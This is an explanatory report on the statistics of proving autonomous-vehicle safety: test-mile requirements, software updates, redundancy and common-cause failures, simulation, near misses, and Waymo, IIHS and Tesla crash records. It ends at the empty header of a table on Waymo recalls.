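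These calculations also treat each mile as independent of the last. If a car circles the same block a thousand times, its miles show little about how it would drive on other streets, so they provide less evidence than the formula suggests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. It shows that confidence in a car can keep rising towards certainty when its record includes some failures. A long record with no failures is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the car is reliable or that every mile was much like the one before.

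### Does a software update reset the count?

All these distances assume that the car does not change during the test, but companies update their software often. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* takes the strictest view, that an update during a test would require restarting the validation. If so, even the fleet of 100,000 private cars could prove Shashua's 1,000-fold target only if the company left its software unchanged for four years.

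There is a good reason to take the strict view even for a small correction. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. A car may have had one death in a billion miles before an update. If the update introduces a braking fault, those miles provide no evidence about it, because the fault did not exist when they were driven.

An improving trend does not remove this doubt. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements. After they corrected the models for past errors, the best ones predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommend such models for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Even when a model has predicted well for years, no one can tell from it that the latest update has broken the trend until failures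 occur.

Some of the count can arguably also be kept if a separate safety subsystem prevents most serious crashes and the update leaves it alone, because the car's overall failure rate may then change very little. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation. An update to the main driving software can put the car in new kinds of dangerous situations, which the unchanged subsystem may handle less well than the old ones.

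Their 2020 paper calculates how much the old version's miles should count as evidence that the new version is safe. The assessor also states how probable they think it is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In the earlier example, the old version has just completed its 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
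|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With complete confidence, the old miles count in full. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles of driving, more than a quarter of the original test. With 80% confidence, the new version needs well over twice as much driving as the old one did, even though the old miles still count. This happens because the assessor had direct evidence for the old version's safety subsystem, but knows the new version only by comparison with the old. If the company can produce the same direct evidence for the new version, it may do better to start again.

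The chance that an update has made the car less safe also grows with the number of updates. If each update has an independent 1% chance of doing so, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of twelve monthly updates will. A company that wants to keep relying on evidence from earlier versions therefore has to show that each change is safe, for example by keeping changes small and separating them from safety functions.

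Moving a car to a new city raises the same question, because its operational profile changes even if its software does not. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for both cases. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative method for combining old and new evidence after such a move. It warns that counting all the old miles can lead to overconfidence, while discarding them wastes information and makes testing more expensive. Weather, route and traffic data can support a claim that the new area has fewer hazards, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give that claim.

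A company can check each version more quickly by counting events that are more common than deaths. By RAND's figures, 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough to show that a new version's crash rate is no higher than the human benchmark. A large fleet can drive that far quickly, and the test would probably detect a version that had become much worse. It would not show that the death rate had stayed the same, because an update could reduce minor collisions while introducing a rare but fatal fault.

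## Can redundancy and simulation replace road miles?

To show by road testing alone that a car fails no more than once per 10 million hours, developers would have to drive it for 30 million hours without a failure. They hope to avoid most of that driving by using redundancy and simulation. With redundant perception systems, they can prove a modest MTBF for each system and calculate how rarely all of them fail at once. In simulation, they can test dangerous encounters as often as they like. Both methods can save a great deal of driving, but the first works only if the redundant systems fail independently, and the second only if the simulator is realistic. Testing whether either condition holds can be almost as hard as testing the car.

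### Two systems that rarely fail together

In Mobileye's 2020 article, Shashua explained redundancy by imagining an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket. The chance that both crash at once is probably the product of their individual chances of crashing. Mobileye therefore builds one complete driving system that uses only cameras and a second that uses only radar and lidar. Other companies mostly feed all their sensors into a single system, which may fail if it depends on a sensor that stops working properly, such as a camera with mud on its lens.

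*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* calculates how often two systems would fail together if each fails once per 10,000 hours. Each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in a given hour, so the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once per 100 million hours. The paper calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, though its own figure of 50,000 hours for human drivers implies 2,000 times. Each system needs only about 30,000 failure-free hours to show an MTBF of 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, which 100 cars driving eight hours a day could complete in under six weeks.

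The product depends on the unit of time. Squaring the hourly chance of failure gives the chance that both systems fail at some point in the same hour. The same calculation per minute gives one joint failure per 6 billion hours for the same car. To get a meaningful answer, engineers need to know how long each failure lasts. If failures last only a second or so, two of them will almost never overlap by coincidence, and nearly all joint failures will have a shared cause.

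Let λ be the failure rate of each system and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. Using the paper's hourly calculation for the rest, the rate of joint failures is about

βλ + [(1 − β)λ]².

| Share of failures with a common cause | MTBF for both systems failing together |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
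| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If 1% of failures share a cause, the joint MTBF falls from 100 million hours to about 1 million. The pair still fails a hundred times less often than either system alone, so the second system is well worth having. But the car misses the target of 10 million hours by a factor of ten.

That target can be met only if no more than about one failure in 1,100 has a common cause. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to observe about 3,300 failures of one system, none shared with the other. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 33 million hours, slightly longer than testing the whole car directly. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high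 reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

Engineers could collect failures faster by driving in fog, low sun and heavy rain, which are also good conditions for finding common causes. Difficult conditions can make failures coincide even when the two systems share no fault. Suppose each system fails once per 10,000 hours on average, but only in the most difficult 1% of hours. Each system then has a 1% chance of failing in any one of those hours. Even if the systems fail independently within those hours, the chance that both fail in any given hour of driving is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the joint MTBF is again a million hours.

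### Voting among three systems

A car with two perception systems also needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports a danger, it will miss a danger only when both do, but it will also brake for every false alarm from either. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out that a disagreement does not show which system is wrong. A car that stops at every disagreement will often interrupt its journey unnecessarily, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. They propose a method for choosing between several driving systems. In their numerical simulations, it was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted fewer journeys.

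*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the 2017 Mobileye paper, proposes settling disagreements among three systems by majority vote. If each system has a probability p of missing a danger in a given hour, the vote misses it only when at least two systems do. If the systems are independent, any given pair has a probability p² of both missing it, and there are three pairs, so the vote misses it with probability at most 3p². To allow for dependence, the paper assumes that a pair fails together with probability at most cp², where c is a constant, so the bound becomes 3cp². The same bound applies to "ghosts", which are detections of dangers that do not exist, so the chance of either kind of error is at most 6cp².

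With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the paper's target of one dangerous sensing error per billion hours. The paper concludes that each system needs a test on the order of 100,000 hours instead of a billion. For 95% confidence, the test would need to be about three times as long, still far shorter than a billion hours.

The bound depends heavily on c. If 1% of each system's failures coincide with a failure of any given other system, a pair fails together with probability 0.01p, so c is 0.01/p, or 1,000 when p is 10⁻⁵. The bound then rises to 6 × 10⁻⁷, or one error per 1.7 million hours. For the same share of common failures, c grows as the individual systems become more reliable.

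The paper argues that c should be small because sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite problem. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog, whereas lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there because its light reflects off particles in the air. These differences are good reasons to expect less dependence than between two cameras, but they do not cover causes unrelated to the sensors. If all three systems use the same map, a mistake in it can cause errors in all of them. If nobody told the developers to detect an overturned lorry, all three may miss one.

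### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers had already tested whether independent work produces independent failures. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote decides between their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to analyse simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

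Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number of inputs with multiple failures would have been about 127, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

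About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, since the specification was clear. Programs from the two universities shared such faults, so the result cannot be due to the students having the same teachers.

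Advocates of N-version programming objected strongly. They included Algirdas Avižienis, who helped develop the method and later co-wrote the standard definitions of fault and failure, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment used a small problem, student programmers, a casual development process and too little testing. They also cited their work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical.

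In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to produce different designs. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran its own experiment and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The abstract of its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that redundancy's success against physical wear does not automatically carry over to software.

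The reply also gives failure rates that show how much voting helped. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of what voting would have achieved if the programs in each experiment had failed independently and all had the average failure rate.

| Experiment | Failures per input, one program | Failures per input, three programs voting | Actual improvement | Improvement if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
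| Kelly, at UCLA | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times | 56 times |
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 18 times | 480 times |

Voting helped in all three experiments. But the gap between the actual and calculated improvement was largest for the most reliable programs, and a self-driving car needs systems far more reliable than any of these. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the implied value of c is about 27. Three experiments with different problems and inputs cannot establish a trend, but one would expect the gap to grow with reliability if testing removes mistakes unique to one program more easily than mistakes the programs share.

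The critics were right that a program of a few hundred lines is weak evidence of how dependent failures will be in other systems. Knight and Leveson accepted this and limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Their programs also all received the same input, whereas a camera and a radar receive different signals, so failures in perception systems could be more independent, but someone would have to measure this. The experiment remains valuable because it put the burden of proving independence on anyone who multiplies failure rates.

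Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model may well contain the same misinterpretations of the specification, so the number of versions is a poor guide to how much reliability they add.

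### From a missed object to a collision

Another way to reduce road testing is to measure perception errors, which are more common than crashes, and calculate how many would cause one. *MTBF Model for AVs*, by Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, does this for cars following other cars on German highways. A missed vehicle leads to a collision only if the car is in a situation where the miss matters. If errors and dangerous situations are independent, the collision rate is

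λ = λₚ × p_S,

where λₚ is the rate of severe perception errors and p_S is the share of driving time spent in dangerous situations.

The researchers distinguish errors that understate a danger, such as missing a car, from errors that overstate it, such as detecting one that isn't there. An error matters for safety only if it changes what the car decides to do. Suppose the safe following distance is 60 metres and the car ahead is 50 metres away. An estimate of 55 metres doesn't affect safety because the car will still brake, but an estimate of 65 metres does because the car will carry on.

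The study ignored ghosts because, on the highways it examined, a ghost would cause a severe rear-end collision only if it triggered hard braking for more than a second and the vehicle behind was very close. The study estimated p_S from 150 hours of drone recordings of highway traffic, counting a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the following car was gaining on it and could reach it within five seconds.

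| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. To achieve an MTBF of 1 million hours, a car can therefore have at most one such miss per 200,000 hours. For 10 million hours, the limit is one per 2 million. The paper's introduction gives a looser limit of one per 100,000 hours for the 1-million-hour target, which does not match its table.

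The researchers estimated that human drivers on German highways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours. A car would match that rate if it had one severe miss per 26,000 hours.

The researchers also tried the model on a lidar-based detector from academic research, using 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector missed three objects in ways that could have caused severe collisions, which implied an MTBF of about 25 minutes. A commercial system with several kinds of sensor should do far better. The estimate also treats each of the 17 frames in which an object was missed as a separate error. Counting three errors instead would raise the MTBF to more than two hours. Neither count is quite right, because a car may still have time to brake if it misses an object for a fifth of a second, but may not if it misses it for several seconds.

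Assuming independence is less risky here than for redundant systems. Misses may well be more common in dangerous situations, such as when spray from a lorry obscures the car in front. But even if every severe miss occurred in a dangerous situation, the collision rate would be only five times higher than the model predicts. With redundant systems, a wrong assumption can make the estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

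The model's larger limitations are its scope and its data. It covers only cars following others in a lane, and assumes that a separate set of rules prevents planning mistakes. The speed distribution was still changing as recordings accumulated, so 150 hours were not enough to represent German highway driving. The recordings also show human drivers, who may follow more closely than an automated car would.

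The saving in test hours is modest, since misses are only five times as frequent as collisions. Engineers benefit more from being able to replay recordings. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that a car's own actions have little effect on the range of scenes its sensors record, so engineers can test each new version of the perception software on the same data instead of restarting the road test after every update. However, a company that keeps adjusting its software until it passes the same recordings will eventually fit the software to them, so it also needs new recordings. Recordings cannot test driving decisions in the same way, because other people would have reacted differently if the car had done something else.

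### Making danger common

Simulation can test those decisions, and it can skip the uneventful driving. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a car once every ten hours, and one in a thousand of these cut-ins is sharp. The car handles every gentle cut-in but crashes in one of every thousand sharp ones. It therefore crashes once per million cut-ins, or once every 10 million hours. Engineers would need about 500 million hours of driving to see 50 such crashes.

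In a simulator, they can make half of all cut-ins sharp. If they run 100,000 cut-ins, 50,000 will be sharp, and about 50 will end in a crash. The raw crash rate of 0.05% is far too high because sharp cut-ins are 500 times as common as they are on the road. The engineers correct for this by giving each run a weight, which is the situation's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency. A sharp cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a gentle one has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the number of runs:

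50 × 0.002 / 100,000 = 0.000001.

This is the correct answer of one per million, and it took 100,000 short simulations. Statisticians call the method importance sampling.

The method works well only if the engineers already know where most crashes occur. One crash in a gentle cut-in would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate 21 times as high. If 50,000 gentle runs produce no crash, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the crash rate in gentle cut-ins is below about 6 per 100,000. That would still allow one crash per 160,000 hours of driving. To claim one crash per 10 million hours, they need many more gentle runs or another reason to believe that gentle cut-ins are safe.

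Choosing which situations to make common is difficult when a test involves many vehicles over several minutes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make the simulated vehicles around the test car choose dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the network could learn from the critical ones. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding the simulated traffic by augmented reality, and reported that their method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

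Feng and colleagues also reported that the speed-up did not bias the results, meaning that the weighted results agree, on average, with those of a much longer test in normal simulated traffic. Whether they also match results on real roads depends on how well the model of normal traffic matches real drivers.

Developers increasingly use machine learning to build that model from recorded driving. A learned simulator can make other drivers react in more varied and realistic ways than hand-written rules can, and some also generate simulated sensor data. But recordings contain few crashes or unusual events, so the simulator has the least data where accuracy matters most. It may produce a convincing scene of a car skidding on ice but get the probability of the skid or the car's path wrong.

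### How far can engineers trust a simulator?

Mobileye's 2017 paper argues that proving a simulator realistic is as hard as proving the car safe. Suppose engineers have checked that a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly. They then release a new version that, in rare cases, confuses human drivers by doing something odd and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old version never provoked it, and so may fail to predict the new version's accident rate.

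This example shows that a simulator can fail after an update, but not that validating a simulator is always as hard as validating a car. Engineers can check parts of the simulator separately, such as braking distances on wet roads or how quickly people react to brake lights, and those results remain useful for later versions. They can also compare its predictions with road data for many software versions instead of one. Mobileye was promoting its own formal safety rules as an alternative, so it had a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of simulation.

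A simulator can't measure how often a car crashes in situations it leaves out. Suppose the situations it includes cause one crash per 10 million hours of driving, and the situations it leaves out cause one per million. The true MTBF is about 910,000 hours, but the simulator's estimate will be 10 million hours, and running more simulations won't change that. Reweighting the results won't help either, because a situation that never appears has no results to weight.

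A simulation also needs a way to recognise failures, so Littlewood and Strigini's concern about trusting the program that checks the answers applies to driving. In the Cruise accident, a test that ended at the first contact would have recorded the collision but not the dragging that followed. If an automatic checker misses a random tenth of crashes, the estimated crash rate is only 10% too low, but if it misses every crash of a certain type, the results will show no crashes of that type.

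Checking one system against another creates a similar problem. Knight and Leveson noted that some engineers had tested pairs of programs by assuming that the output was correct whenever both agreed, which hides every mistake the programs share. A company that uses lidar to check its cameras will likewise overlook any object that both miss. These joint failures determine whether redundancy works, so the company needs another way to find them, such as having people examine a sample of recordings.

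Doubts about the simulator also limit how confident its results can make an assessor. If the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator is badly wrong about rare crashes, and has no other evidence about the car, a billion successful simulations cannot make the assessor much more than 90% confident that the car is safe.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

Engineers can also learn more from each mile by counting near misses. One common measure is time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Engineers can count how often this time drops below a threshold, such as one second. If such events are 1,000 times as common as crashes, measuring their rate takes only a thousandth of the driving needed to measure the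 crash rate with the same precision.

To convert a near-miss rate into a crash rate, we need to know what fraction of near misses end in a crash, and that fraction can change. Suppose a car has 1,000 near misses per million hours, and one of them ends in a crash. An update then halves the number of near misses but makes each one ten times as likely to end in a crash. The car now has five crashes per million hours, even though it has fewer near misses.

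A loose definition of a dangerous situation counts too much ordinary driving. By Oboril and colleagues' definition, human drivers spend about a fifth of their time on German highways in potentially dangerous situations, yet severe accidents happen less than once every 100,000 hours. Disengagements are also a poor measure, since almost none of those that Schwall and colleagues simulated led to contact. Simulating each event gives a better estimate than the raw count, but the result then depends on the simulator.

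Near misses predict crashes best when both have the same cause and only timing or luck separates them. A car that often follows too closely will have many near misses before it eventually crashes, but a car that occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at all may have very few before it hits someone. The 2017 Mobileye paper objects to using disengagements to measure safety because the relationship between "almost an accident" and an accident probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases. It offers no data, but the objection is strong because those cases probably account for much of the remaining risk in a well-tested car.

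A developer could test its simulator and near-miss measures by using them to predict, before releasing each software update, how many near misses and minor collisions would occur per million miles. It would then compare the predictions with what happened on the road. If they held for many updates and in several cities, the developer would have good reason to trust them for the next update, at least for events frequent enough to measure.

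## What do the records of driverless fleets show?

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to measure some of their crash rates directly. Crash counts alone are misleading because they grow with the fleet. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But it also had more cars on the road, and most of the crashes were minor. Of the 186 it had reported in the county by autumn 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo car was stopped, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury.

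Dividing crashes by miles removes the effect of fleet size, but the result still depends on what counts as a crash. Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. A rule change in 2025 probably explains some of that fall. Until then, companies had to report even a scrape to a car's underside as it turned into a car park, which a human driver would not report to the police.

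### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, tried to count the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the method, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives more of the figures.

The researchers began with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred, which left 736 crashes. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but usually not if someone had complained of pain and then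 left the scene.

The researchers judged that 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%, were probably reportable. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, Cruise's in 50, Zoox's in 10 and other companies' in 10. Only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies. Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years, which implies that human drivers had about 4 crashes per million miles and would have had about 200 over the distance Waymo covered.

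Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo began limited service only in 2024 and the sample was small.

With 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. This interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the researchers' judgement about which crashes to dismiss. To erase the difference, they would have to have wrongly dismissed about 136 of Waymo's driverless crashes, a large share of the 577 crashes they dismissed across all the companies.

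Another error probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. The researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's cars also carry expensive sensors, so a minor collision is more likely to exceed the damage threshold for a report.

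Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A driving system has more control over whether it hits the vehicle ahead than over whether it is hit from behind.

IIHS concluded that federal reporting is not good enough to monitor a much larger fleet. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. Teoh and colleagues add that, as the number of reports grows, nobody can keep classifying crashes by reading every description.

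### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a similar comparison and updates it regularly. In June 2026, it reported results for more than 220 million rider-only miles driven through the end of March (Waymo, 2026). Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any injury. A September update extended the record to 271.3 million miles, through the end of June. The totals in this table are calculated from the reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo reports.

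| Crashes counted | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The expected numbers depend on a human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build it from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

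They then count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo car that another driver hits after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, so it should be compared with one crash per 100 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as comparing it with the higher one.

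The researchers raise the benchmark for crashes with any injury by nearly half to account for the 32% that people don't report. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

Finally, they adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average three per million. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with five per million, the rate human drivers would average on the same mix of streets.

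The benchmark differs much more between cities than Waymo's own crash rate does.

| Area | Rider-only miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
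| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

San Francisco accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. If the human benchmark for San Francisco were too high, the overall reduction would be overstated. Excluding the city lowers the reduction from 82% to about 73%, so the result does not depend on San Francisco alone. In Austin, IIHS found no improvement in a small sample. The data now show a large improvement there over 21 million miles, although the two analyses count different crashes.

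Waymo's cars have about a sixth as many injury crashes as the benchmark and about a nineteenth as many serious ones, far short of Shashua's 1,000-fold target. But Shashua was counting accidents caused by the car's own perception failures, while Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and IIHS's results suggest that the Waymo car is usually the one in front.

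### How fair is the comparison?

One objection is that Waymo's cars carry fewer people who could be injured. They never have a driver, and they are sometimes empty on the way to a passenger or a charging depot. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%. This answers the objection well for moderately severe crashes, but it does not show how much empty seats contribute to the 95% reduction in serious injuries. That reduction is based on only three crashes, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

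Critics also note that the cars drive in limited conditions. Waymo accepts that its cities have little snow, and that it cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day, which affects crash risk. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are probably safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies currently allow them to operate. The benchmark uses local surface streets, so the comparison is fair for those streets but provides no evidence about snow or freeways.

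Waymo also runs the analysis itself, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, so a mistake in the calculations is unlikely. But IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so it could not have detected a crash that Waymo failed to report. Some sceptics told the newspaper that companies have an incentive to under-report crashes. Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that NHTSA can investigate discrepancies.

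The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. The study did not separate out drunk or distracted drivers.

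The averages also combine many versions of Waymo's software. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so a version that runs for four weeks covers about 16 million miles. At current rates, it would have about 11 injury crashes, and the chance of at least one crash with a serious injury would be less than one in five. Waymo would probably notice within a month or two if an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, but it could not tell from crash records alone whether the update had doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes.

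### Tesla and other fleets

Waymo's results do not show that driverless cars in general are safe. William Riggs, who directs a research programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry. Companies use different sensors, and Tesla's cars, for example, do not use the lidar that Waymo and Zoox rely on.

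Tesla's robotaxis have driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised, less than 1% of Waymo's total. At the rate implied by IIHS's study, human drivers would have about eight police-reportable crashes over that distance. A fleet with Waymo's crash rate would average two or three. To show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less often than people do, Tesla could have no more than three, and even a fleet with Waymo's crash rate would have about a one-in-four chance of exceeding that number.

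Anyone calculating Tesla's crash rate must also separate miles with a safety monitor on board from miles without one. Monitors prevent some crashes, as Waymo's early test operators did, so including supervised miles can make a driverless fleet look safer than it is. Including supervised crashes but not supervised miles makes it look worse. In the IIHS study, 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened under supervision, so dividing all 89 by the driverless miles alone would have made Waymo's crash rate 39% too high.

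Hours of service also affect comparisons with human drivers. In autumn 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was still working on detecting pets in the dark. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so comparing a fleet that stops at 11 p.m. with people who drive at all hours would favour the fleet.

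### Do driverless cars cause fewer deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's record is too short to settle this question. At the human death rate used in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, 1.09 per 100 million miles, 220 million miles of human driving would result in about 2.4 deaths. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers would have been only 91%. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number of deaths rises to 2.96 and the confidence to 94.8%. Reaching 95% would take 275 million miles without a fatal crash, which is about one more week of driving for Waymo.

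But its cars have been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times describes three:

- In San Francisco, a collision involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo car killed one person and an animal. It was the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car with no safety driver.
- In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car, was thrown into the road and died.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a Waymo car was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian.

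The newspaper reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Only the first two fall within the 271.3 million miles, which end in June 2026 and exclude Dallas. Two deaths, when 2.96 were expected, are weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths about 43% of the time. By the same method, the fleet would have to drive about 580 million miles with only two deaths to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

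This comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo. RAND's rate divides all road deaths by the miles that all vehicles drive, so a death in a two-car collision counts once against both cars' combined miles. Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if another driver caused it. In the United States in 2024, a vehicle was involved in a fatal crash about once per 59 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in four or five fatal crashes instead of two. But a fleet no safer than average would have a 16% chance of being in two or fewer, and the national rate includes rural roads and freeways where crashes are more often deadly.

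Waymo does not claim that its cars have reduced deaths. It has published a benchmark for fatal crashes but says its cars have not driven far enough to be compared with it. It instead cites a simulation study of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that human drivers cause. They don't show how many deaths to expect from errors that only an automated car would make, because the study only simulated crashes that human drivers had.

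### Recalls of a fleet with few crashes

Waymo's crash rate stayed low, but the company repeatedly recalled its cars because they failed in particular situations. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive.

| Filed | Vehicles | Failure |
|---|---|---|
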